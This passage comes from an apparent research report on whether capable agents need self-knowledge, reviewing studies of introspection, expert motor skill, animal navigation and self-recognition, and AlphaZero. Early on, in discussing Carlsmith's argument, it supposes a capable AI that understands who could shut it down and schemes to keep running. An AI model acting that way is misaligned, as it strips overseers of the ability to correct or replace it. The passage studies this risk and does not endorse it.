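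The experiment also included outsiders, who each saw all the choices one person had made and earned a bonus for working out the weights. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below that of the people who had made the choices. This result meets the stricter test that Nisbett and Wilson set and is good evidence for some privileged access. Morris and colleagues concede that people might have drawn on memories of earlier choices rather than introspection, though people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

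The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

In a student thesis, Farber (2026) reported the opposite for food. Farber gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways, and only 12.9% correctly named the feature that had influenced them most, compared with the 11.1% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices may be too few to reveal which feature mattered most. Morris and colleagues used 100 because they had found in simulations that they needed a large number.

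The findings about shoppers and renters are more compatible than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The renters weighed features listed in a table, and the experimenters had told them to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers responded to an item's position, which they never thought of as a feature. People seem to report fairly well on what they deliberately weigh, but badly on what affects them without their noticing. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less accurate outside the laboratory, since the options in real choices are seldom laid out in a table.

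### What the mistaken subjects still knew

Hardly any of this bears on situational awareness, since the shopper who was wrong about her reasons still knew where she was and what she was doing. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people have a great deal of private knowledge, including their own history, what they are attending to and what they are sensing, and that people know more than observers do about their own emotions and plans.

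Carlsmith's argument about AI relies on knowledge of circumstances and power. An office manager may not know that she prefers the last candidate she interviews, yet know who could dismiss her and how to make that harder. Her poor introspection wouldn't prevent her from scheming to keep her job. So evidence that people misdescribe their mental processes gives little reason to expect a capable AI system to fail to understand its position.

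The researchers deliberately kept participants unaware of part of their situation. The shoppers thought they were answering a consumer survey, and the people judging faces did not know the experimenter was swapping photographs. Both groups could do the task without knowing its purpose, because the purpose did not affect which stockings felt softer or which face was prettier. It would have mattered to someone who was also trying to impress a psychologist. But these gaps were small, and participants otherwise understood their situation well.

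### How well people know their abilities

Competent people more plausibly need to know how good their abilities are, because this affects which jobs they accept and how they do them. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's ratings of their own ability with tests, grades or supervisors' opinions. The average correlation was 0.29.

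That number means that if you pick two people at random and predict that the one who rates herself higher will perform better, you will be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This assumes that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve.

How accurately people judge their own ability depends heavily on the skill. The correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.63 for competence in a language, 0.22 for medical skills, and only 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan found that people judge themselves better on specific abilities than on broad ones, and on tasks that are familiar, simple and objectively scored. Someone who practises free throws sees whether each shot goes in, but a manager may wait years to learn whether she hires well, and flattery may mislead her in the meantime.

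People can know what they are able to do even when the correlation is low, because it compares people on the same skill. Two surgeons may be wrong about which of them is better, while both know that they can remove an appendix and can't fly an airliner. Much of the self-knowledge that keeps people out of trouble is this coarse, and the studies barely test it. The correlation also misses errors that everyone shares. If every student overestimated their mark by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1.

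### Developers who thought AI was helping

Experts can misjudge even how quickly they do their usual work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet the programmers believed that the tools were speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

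The programmers remained good at programming, but their mistake affected their choice of method. On the central estimate, a job that took ten hours without AI would take nearly twelve with it, so a programmer who chose AI to finish sooner would lose almost two hours. She might still prefer to work that way if it was more pleasant. She couldn't detect the loss from her code, because she does each job only once and can't compare the two times.

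METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers worked about 18% faster with AI and the newcomers about 4% faster, though both margins of error included a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason.

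The people with the most faith in the tools were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The programmers' optimism may have been wrong about the tools of early 2025 and closer to the truth about later ones, but the second trial can't show how close.

### Does insight go with better performance?

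If self-knowledge matters for competence, people who have more of it should tend to perform better. Most research on this concerns students' metacognition, meaning how they monitor and steer their own thinking. For example, a student uses metacognition when she notices that she hasn't understood a page and rereads it. A 2018 meta-analysis by Ohtani and Hisasaka found a weak positive correlation between students' metacognition and their results, some of which remained after controlling for intelligence.

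Part of the link may exist because competence produces insight. Zell and Krizan describe a "double burden" on unskilled people, who perform badly and also lack the knowledge to see it. Someone who knows no grammar can't find the errors in her own essay. Teaching her grammar would help her both write a better essay and judge it more accurately, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that insight improves performance.

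Other kinds of self-insight show no such link. In the study of homes and films, people who scored higher on a test of reasoning were not significantly better at reporting how they had made their choices. The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) describes a University of Toronto study that found no relation between how accurately people judged their abilities and how satisfied they were with life, though satisfaction is a poor guide to performance.

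The metacognition that goes with good results is mostly knowledge of how a task is going. A student who has one evening to revise two chapters before an exam does best to spend it on the chapter she knows less well. To do that, she needs to know which chapter it is, but she doesn't need to understand how her memory works.

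## Do experts perform without watching themselves?

With practice, people carry out the details of a skill without attending to them, and they seem to lose little by not knowing how they do it. A skilled golfer may putt worse if she keeps track of her swing, although a student gains by keeping track of how well she knows each chapter. Skilled performers still need some general knowledge of themselves, such as which foot they kick better with or how tired they are.

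### From separate steps to a skill

The psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described in 1967 how practice changes the control of a skill. A beginner holds the steps in working memory and attends to them one at a time. Someone learning to drive thinks about the clutch, then the gear lever, then the clutch again. Later she joins the steps together and makes fewer errors. Eventually she no longer needs to attend to each step and can change gear while talking to a passenger.

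Psychologists test for this change by giving people a second task. In a 1979 experiment, ice hockey players steered a puck around a line of pylons while naming shapes on a screen. Novices handled the puck much worse than they did without the second task, but experienced players did not. Beilock, Carr and colleagues point out in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002) that novices also look at the puck more, so they may have done worse because they had to look away from it to see the screen. Beilock and Carr had therefore asked golfers to listen for a spoken word while putting. Experienced golfers putted as well as before and remembered the words as well as people who only listened. Novices did worse at both.

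### When attention returns to the steps

If experts don't need to attend to the steps, doing so might harm their performance. Beilock and colleagues asked 21 experienced golfers to putt at a target up to 1.5 metres away. In one round the golfers listened for a particular tone, and in another they watched their swing and said "stop" when the club came to rest. They missed by 13.7 cm on average when listening and by 19.4 cm when watching the swing. They had missed by 15.1 cm in an opening practice round with no extra task.

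In a second experiment, ten experienced footballers and ten novices, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around cones with one foot at a time. In one condition they kept track of which side of the foot was touching the ball, and in another they listened for a word. Their average times in seconds were as follows.

| Player and foot | Practice | Watching the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
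| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Experienced players were 1.8 seconds slower with the right foot when they watched it than when they listened for a word, but 1.2 seconds faster with the left. The effect of attention therefore depends on how well a person has practised a movement, and an expert may still need to watch some movements. Each time in the table comes from only ten people making two runs each, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain. Everyone also practised first, which may explain some of the novices' later improvement.

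The psychologist Rich Masters argues that conscious control does harm by splitting a routine back into the small movements that practice had joined together. The performer must then start each movement separately, which is slower and adds chances of error between movements. Masters calls this "reinvestment", because the performer puts her explicit knowledge of the rules back into a skill that no longer needs it. He thinks people are especially likely to do so under pressure, and that this is one reason they choke, or perform well below their usual standard.

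If watching themselves makes people choke, those who are used to it should choke less. Beilock and Carr tested this in a study that Scientific American reported in 2001. They trained 54 novice golfers in one of three ways: normally, with a distracting second task, or in front of a camera after being told that a golf professional would criticise the film. Training in front of the camera eliminated choking, while training with a distraction did not help.

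Mental work can fail under pressure for a different reason. In arithmetic experiments, people choked only on hard problems they had not practised much, apparently because worry used up the working memory they needed. They may have been paying too little attention to the task, whereas golfers may choke because they attend too much to their swing. The golf results are therefore a poor guide to tasks that a person has to reason through each time.

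Evidence from questionnaires is weaker than the putting experiments would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Association Between Movement Specific Reinvestment and Motor Performance* (Tang, Mak and colleagues, 2023) found no overall link between people's tendency to control their movements consciously and how well they moved. It did find that people with this tendency performed worse under pressure, when the task involved handling an object, or when the measure was speed. Sparks and colleagues (2021) studied 147 rowers in real races and found that how they finished was related to self-consciousness about their movements but not to conscious control of them. The rowers filled in the questionnaire after racing, so a bad result could have influenced their answers.

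### Attending to the club or to the arms

Gabriele Wulf, who studies how people learn movements, proposed that performers should attend to the effect they want to have (which she calls an external focus) rather than to their bodies (an internal focus). In her first experiments, in 1998, people on a ski simulator learned better when told to think about its wheels than when told to think about their feet. Many coaches and physiotherapists now recommend an external focus.

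The published studies favour this advice. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua and colleagues, 2021) combined 73 studies of performance and 40 of learning. An external focus improved immediate performance by 0.26 standard deviations and learning by 0.58.

McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, reanalysed the same data and found strong signs of publication bias. If small studies are published only when their results are impressive, published small studies will report larger effects than big ones. They fitted 36 statistical models, many of which assumed some form of this bias, and gave more weight to the models that fit the data better. The estimated benefit fell to 0.01 for immediate performance and to 0.15 for performance on a later test of learning. The data were more than five times as likely if there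 was no average effect on immediate performance as if there was one. For learning, the data favoured neither possibility by much.

A critical post on the blog Replication Index argues that this method can overcorrect because it pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. But none of the original studies had registered their plans in advance, and at least one finding, from *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running*, was not reproduced in a 2025 repeat listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

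An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. McKay and colleagues estimate that the true effect on performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If so, attending to the body would help in nearly as many situations as it would hurt, though flaws in the studies could explain some of the variation.

This reanalysis does not overturn the finding that golfers putted worse when they watched their swing than when they listened to tones, because it concerns which of two things a person should attend to. It is still a reason for caution about that finding, which comes from a small experiment in a neighbouring field.

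### What catchers believe about catching

Experts could ignore the details of a skill and still know them. But experiments on catching suggest that many people don't know these details even when asked.

A fielder can catch a ball without calculating where it will land. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) reports that when a ball comes straight towards him, he watches it and adjusts his running so that his gaze keeps tilting upwards, but more and more slowly. He runs forward if his gaze starts to drop, because the ball will land in front of him, and backs away if his gaze tilts up faster and faster, because the ball will go over his head.

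The rule works because of the geometry of a falling ball. Suppose a ball is on its way to a catcher's eyes, leaves from the same height and meets no air resistance. Let *v* be its horizontal speed, *T* the total time of flight and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. After time *t* it is still v(T − t) away and is (g/2)·t·(T − t) above eye level. The tangent of the angle of gaze α is the height divided by the distance:

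tan α = (g/2)·t·(T − t) / ( v(T − t) ) = g·t / (2v)

So tan α rises at a constant rate until the catch. For a throw from 20 metres that takes two seconds, the angle is about 14° after half a second, 26° after one second, 36° after one and a half, and 44° just before the catch. The ball begins to fall after one second, but the catcher's gaze keeps rising.

Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze. Some credited experience. Others said they judged from the highest point of the ball's flight, which a person facing the ball can't see because their gaze keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes through it.

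In the next experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during various throws. For a catch at eye level, the students earned an average of 28% of the marks. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this as about the other throws, which they described far better.

Nine people caught balls while concentrating on their gaze, then chose a description of how it had moved from a list. Film of the catch closest to eye level showed that their gaze had risen throughout, but only one person chose that description. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment. More skilled players were more confident in their answers but no more accurate, though only two of the nine counted as skilled.

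The answer "up and then constant" is only slightly wrong, since gaze rises slowly near the end. Reed and colleagues reply that fielders in earlier experiments controlled such changes at even steeper angles, so their visual systems must have detected them. Most participants were also ordinary players rather than experts. They could still catch, though many believed that their gaze went up and then down, and a fielder who ran so as to make that happen would never reach the ball.

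The false belief does no harm while a person is catching because it doesn't affect how he runs. It could do harm if he became a coach and taught children to watch for the top of the ball's flight.

### Dreyfus and his critics

Philosophers disagree about whether experts attend to their own performance. Hubert Dreyfus argued that an expert who is fully absorbed in a task responds to the situation without reflecting on it. *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011) quotes his claim that fully absorbed action leaves no place for mindfulness. Dreyfus accepted that experts sometimes deliberate to improve, but saw no role for deliberation while things are going well.

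Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, replies that experts often think about what they are doing while they do it, and perform no worse. *Cognition in Skilled Action* (Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, 2016) offers a theory of how this could work, in which almost all skilled action is a "mesh" of thought and automatic processes. The automatic processes manage the details, while thought adapts the action to the circumstances. A driver on an icy road, for instance, decides to brake early and leave a longer gap, but doesn't think about how to move her foot.

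The putting experiment fits both views, since both predict that watching the swing will hurt performance. Golfers putted no worse while listening for tones, but this is only weak support for Dreyfus, because putting on an indoor carpet from nine fixed spots required little thought. A better test would distract golfers on a sloping outdoor green, where they have to choose a line for each putt.

The footballers' results with the left foot are harder for Dreyfus to explain. They had competed for an average of 13 years, yet they dribbled faster with the left foot when they attended to it. He could answer that they were not experts with that foot, but any real match involves such half-mastered movements, so a player benefits from noticing which ones need attention. Toner and Moran (2016), in *On the importance of critical thinking*, similarly argue that elite athletes must alternate between attending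 to their bodies and attending to the effects of their movements to keep improving.

Both sides also appeal to how performing feels to experts, which is weak evidence. Experienced golfers remember individual putts poorly, so a golfer who recalls no monitoring may have forgotten it. A dancer who says that thinking about a step improved it may be wrong about the cause, since people often misjudge what influences their choices. The experiments fit the mesh theory somewhat better, but none of them tested experts who were deprived of higher-level attention on a task that clearly needed it.

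### Pilots and controllers

Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators seems to bear more directly on the question, because it has long used the term "situation awareness". In this field the term means knowledge of the task environment, which is different from an AI system's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training. A pilot in a simulator who could locate every nearby aircraft would get full marks for situation awareness even if she believed she was really flying.

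The engineer Mica Endsley developed the standard model of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An air traffic controller perceives two aircraft on her screen, comprehends that they are at the same height on crossing paths, and projects that they will come too close in three minutes. To measure this awareness, researchers often freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening.

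Endsley considered situation awareness the single most important factor in the success of aviation missions. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites this view along with a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps, in which a lack of awareness was the leading cause. But accident reviews tend to favour such explanations, because investigators already know what the crew should have noticed and don't study flights on which a crew missed something and landed safely.

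Studies that measure both awareness and performance find a weak link between the two. Bakdash et al. (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, about as weak as the link between people's ratings of their own abilities and their actual performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The researchers warn that training that improves awareness may not improve performance much.

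Endsley's own 2019 synthesis had been more favourable. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that it selected and scored earlier results by statistical significance, which exaggerates the link. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate association with performance. Both camps therefore accept that a link exists but dispute its strength.

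A weak correlation doesn't mean that operators could do without knowledge of their surroundings. Trained controllers may all know enough to do the job, in which case the remaining differences matter little. The relationship may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found for teams of fighter pilots in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, and an ordinary correlation can understate a curved relationship. Questions may also miss some of what operators know. For example, a fielder uses his angle of gaze to catch a ball but would be unable to answer questions about it a moment later.

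### What experts still keep track of

Experts can stop tracking how they produce a well-practised movement. The golfers did not need to follow the club, and the catchers did not need to know what their eyes were doing. Such knowledge would not have improved their next action, and trying to use it could have made the action worse.

Knowledge of ability is different. The experienced footballers knew that they were worse with the left foot, and when timed in practice they took about a second longer with it. A player who is free to choose a foot can use that fact without knowing anything about how either foot works. A fielder likewise has to know roughly how fast he can run, so that he can decide whether to go for a catch or, if he can't reach the ball in time, hang back and stop it after it bounces.

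An expert's best action also depends on how tired she is and how much time is left, and she needs to know when to stop. A rower who sprints too early tires before the finish, so her best pace depends on her fatigue and the distance left. A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake should let a colleague take over, even if she doesn't know why they are shaking.

The laboratory experiments show little about how well experts make such judgments, because the experimenters made most of them. A light showed the golfers where to putt from, and they stopped after 20 putts. The experimenter told the footballers which foot to use and gave them a break after every two runs. The results show how well experts perform when someone else decides what they attempt and when they rest.

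## What can animals do without an evident self-model?

Unlike the golfers and footballers in those experiments, wild animals must decide for themselves what to attempt and when to rest. Insects and spiders, some with brains small enough to fit on a pinhead, navigate, plan routes and provision several nests at once, though nobody has shown that they have a concept of themselves. But even an ant keeps track of one fact about itself, and failing the standard tests for a richer self-model doesn't prove that an animal lacks one.

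### How an ant finds its way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage on salt pans with almost no landmarks. Their trips can cover up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, after which they walk more or less straight back to the nest. They do this by path integration, keeping a running record of their direction and distance from the starting point.

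*Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ant gets its direction from light in the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from its own steps and the ground moving past its eyes. *Walking on inclines* reports that ants judge distance just as well when carrying food home, so they don't seem to measure it by effort.

Suppose each stretch *i* of the walk has length dᵢ and direction θᵢ, measured anticlockwise from east. The ant's position relative to the nest is then

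x = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ, y = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ

and the way home is (−x, −y). An ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest, which lies to the south and somewhat west. It needs to store only the running total, so it can forget the route.

Ants can also combine two of these records. Voegeli and colleagues taught ants to find food at feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and at feeder B, 5.7 metres away in a different direction. High-walled channels hid the landscape. The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel that ran past A in line with B. Of 60 ants, 40 headed first towards B, while ants that knew only A split almost evenly between the two directions. The walls also distorted the ants' view of the sky, and the ants searched closer to where their distorted compass would have placed B than to where B was. An ant can find such a shortcut by subtracting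 one stored direction and distance from another, although many researchers had treated these shortcuts as proof of a mental map.

The same system fails if someone moves an ant from the food to the nest entrance. The ant can smell the nest and see its nestmates going in and out, yet it runs away from the nest, as far as it would have had to run to get home from the food. Its record returns to zero only once it is inside. This failure does little harm in nature, where ants have to walk home.

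If a self-model is a representation of an agent that the agent uses to choose its actions, then the ant's record of its position is a very small self-model. The record is also self-locating information, since it concerns where this particular ant is. The ant doesn't need to know what kind of thing it is or how it keeps the record.

### Planning a detour and remembering a hiding place

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout route. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each spider stood on a tower and saw two boxes, one containing lures made from prey and the other containing pieces of leaf. A raised walkway led to each box. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and walk away from it to the start of the correct walkway. The researchers removed the lures once the spider had left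 the tower, so it couldn't steer by looking at them. Each spider had one trial and no training, and 251 spiders took the correct walkway while 15 took the wrong one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes creatures that inherit their solutions, creatures that learn by trial and error, and "Popperian" creatures that work out a plan before acting. Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is Popperian. To plan, the spider has to know where it is and what it can cross, but not what kind of animal it is. If Cross and colleagues are right, an animal can do something like Carlsmith's agentic planning without any sign of strategic awareness.

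However, a simpler process might explain the result. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders passed a similar test and seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. A spider could trace the walkway back from the prey with its eyes and remember where the walkway begins, without imagining itself walking either route.

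In 1998 Clayton and Dickinson showed that scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and when. Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*, adapted the test for monkeys, which remembered what and where but not when. The jays may remember hiding the food as something that happened to them. But they could also manage by keeping track of how long ago the food was hidden, without remembering the event itself, just as a cook can tell how old a bag of frozen soup is from its date even if she has forgotten making it.

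### The wasp that repeats itself

Philosophers and computer scientists have often used one story to show that clever insect behaviour can be mindless. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett retold the story for 30 years.

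*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described the experiment in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions, but he also found another colony of the same species whose wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. Later researchers got mixed results too. In the most systematic study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

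Repeating the visit may also be sensible. Some wasps go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that the routine helps stop prey getting stuck in the tunnel. Another species of digger wasp looks after several nests at once, visits each without prey to check on the larva, and then brings a suitable number of caterpillars. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and showed that a single visit could affect what the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

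Dennett calls cases like these "competence without comprehension", meaning that an agent does something well without understanding why it works. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) finds the idea in Darwin's theory, which implies that a process with no knowledge of design can produce a well-designed animal, and in Alan Turing's work, which has a similar implication for computing machines. The phrase still applies after Keijzer's correction, because a wasp that breaks out of the loop on her fifth visit needn't know what the visits are for.

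But comprehension in this sense is different from self-knowledge. A man following a recipe may not know why the dough has to rest, but still know that he is slow at kneading and that his guests arrive at seven. The wasp's lack of insight into her routine doesn't show whether she keeps track of facts about herself, such as which nests she has already visited.

### Fish in front of a mirror

The best-known test for a concept of self is the one the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised for chimpanzees in 1970. A researcher marks a part of an animal's body that the animal can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it tries to touch or remove the mark when it can see the mirror but not when it can't. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) gives these approximate pass rates.

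| Species | Animals tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | 40% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Gorilla | 15 | 30% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 30% |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 94% |

Monkeys, dogs, cats and parrots usually fail the mirror test. Gallup and a colleague argued in 2020 that the evidence that animals recognize themselves is conclusive only for chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans.

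The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, is the most disputed case. In their 2022 experiments, Kohda and colleagues injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin of each fish's throat. All 14 fish scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did so without one. In an earlier study, three of four fish had passed the mirror test.

Critics suspected that the fish could feel the injection. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, also found their odd movements in front of the mirror hard to interpret. The 2022 experiments answer the first objection fairly well. Fish ignored blue and green marks, which should have felt the same as brown ones. After deeper injections, fish scraped their throats with or without a mirror. Seeing another fish with a brown mark had no effect.

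The behaviour of fish that had never seen a mirror is harder to explain. Five of nine scraped within two hours, and Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to say that this was too soon for the fish to have learned whose reflection it was. When six of nine did so in a later experiment, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, took it as evidence that wrasse have a sense of self before they first see a mirror. The order of events partly supports this interpretation, since the fish scraped only after they had stopped making unusual movements in front of the mirror.

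The best evidence that wrasse recognise themselves comes from photographs, which, unlike mirror images, don't move with the fish. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that wrasse with experience of mirrors attacked pictures of strangers, but not pictures of themselves or of their own face on a stranger's body. This suggests that the fish remember what they look like. However, the same group and its collaborators produced all these results, and critics want other laboratories to repeat them.

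Failing the mirror test proves much less than passing it. Every wrasse would have failed if the mark had been blue. Gorillas tend to avoid looking at faces, and dogs, which rely heavily on smell, have passed a version that uses odours. The test also doesn't measure whether recognising itself helps an animal do anything else. Pigs and African grey parrots can use a mirror to get information without trying to remove a mark. Kohda and colleagues think that such animals may recognise themselves, while others think that using a mirror as a tool doesn't require self-recognition.

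### Monkeys that decline a test

Recognizing its own face does little to help an animal decide which tasks to attempt. Tests of metacognition come closer to measuring the self-knowledge that would help. The psychologist David Smith and his colleagues asked macaques to judge, for example, how densely dots filled a picture. The monkeys got food for a correct answer and had to wait after a wrong one. They could also press a symbol to skip to the next trial, and they did so more often when the judgment was hard.

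Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could sometimes decline a test on it in return for a less attractive food. If monkeys can tell when they have forgotten, they should decline those tests and do better on the ones they accept. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were right more often on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take.

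Smith took such behaviour to show that monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, offer a first-order explanation, in which the monkey thinks about the world but not about its own thoughts. On this account, the monkey prefers to skip because it expects little good to come of either answer.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *p* be the chance that the animal's best guess is right. Say that food is worth 1, a wait costs *c* and skipping is worth 0. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)c, which is better than skipping only if

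p > c / (1 + c)

If a wait counts as a penalty of 1.5, the animal should skip whenever *p* is below 0.6. If the penalty is 0.5, it should skip only when *p* is below a third. Even a blind guess between two answers is right half the time, so an animal that hardly minds waiting would never skip.

Capuchin monkeys rarely used a symbol that let them skip a trial when they had two options, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that they might just be less sensitive to risk. When a later experiment gave them six options, so that a blind guess would succeed less than 20% of the time, they began to skip the hard trials.

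Carruthers and Williams also cite a study of people who did both a skipping task like the monkeys' and one in which they reported how confident they were. If both tasks drew on the same awareness of uncertainty, people who did well on one should have done well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Carruthers and Williams accept that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so.

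The memory experiments are harder to explain on the first-order view. Hampton's monkeys had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they had no difficult picture in front of them. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) found that six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test. Hampton (2019) concludes that some of this behaviour seems to rest on introspection. A defender of the first-order view can reply that a faint memory makes the test look unpromising, just as a blurred picture does. Critics answer that a process which compares the strength of an animal's own memories or plans is already a kind of metacognition.

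Resolving this dispute, which also arises over introspection in language models, would only partly settle how much an agent can do without self-knowledge. On either account, the monkey's choice of whether to skip a trial reflects its chance of success, which depends on its eyesight and memory. A monkey with sharper eyes should skip fewer trials with the same pictures. So information about the monkey's abilities affects what it does, even if the monkey never thinks "I am not sure".

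### Familiar problems and new ones

Evolution has solved many of the problems these animals face. Just as a programmer can write a chess engine's rules for using the clock to suit its speed, natural selection can give an ant a rule for when to reset its record of its position. The rule works as long as the ant's circumstances resemble those of its ancestors.

This makes animals a poor guide to the work Carlsmith has in mind, where situations are too new for much trial and error. An ant's success on a salt pan shows that an agent can do without much self-knowledge when trial and error over many generations has already shaped its behavior.

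Animals sometimes solve new problems. The spiders had never seen a tower or a walkway like the ones in the experiment. Keijzer also describes a digger wasp on a steep slope. Her caterpillar slid away six times while she turned round at the burrow. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

But in both cases the new problem was in the animal's surroundings. The spider's legs and the wasp's jaws worked as they always had, so each animal could rely on whatever it had inherited or learned about its own abilities. The researchers who carried ants to the nest entrance changed a fact about the ants themselves, which was their position relative to the nest. The ants ran away from the nest despite plenty of evidence that they were home.

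## How far do game-playing and control systems get with no model of themselves?

The ants made mistakes when researchers changed something about the ants themselves. Game programs seldom face that problem, because nothing on the board can alter the computer that chooses the moves. Some play far better than any human with almost no information about themselves. Systems that control physical equipment have also done well, though engineers usually supply the facts about the equipment. Game programs run into trouble when an opponent studies them, and control systems do when the equipment breaks.

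### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

1. A neural network takes the position as input. It outputs a probability for each move and a number for the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
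2. The program searches ahead by simulating many lines of play. In each line it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far and have had few tries. The network evaluates each new position that the search reaches.
3. The program picks a move according to how often the search tried it.

After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce an error, which for one position is

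(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here *z* is the actual result, *v* is the predicted result, πₐ is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move. If the network predicted 0.6 and the game was a draw, the first term is 0.36.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In a shogi match of the same length, it beat the champion program, Elmo, by 90 wins to 8. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Each program had one minute per move, so AlphaZero never had to choose how much time to spend on a move.

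AlphaZero's input describes the game but not the computer, the developers or the opponent. But AlphaZero has a narrow self-model. Training pushes its move probabilities towards the choices of its own search, so they are predictions of what AlphaZero will do, much like Self-AIXI's. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that such programs use the same predictions for the other player's moves. AlphaZero therefore plans as if it were playing against itself.

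### A planner whose world is a game

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which has to learn what its moves lead to and does so with three functions.

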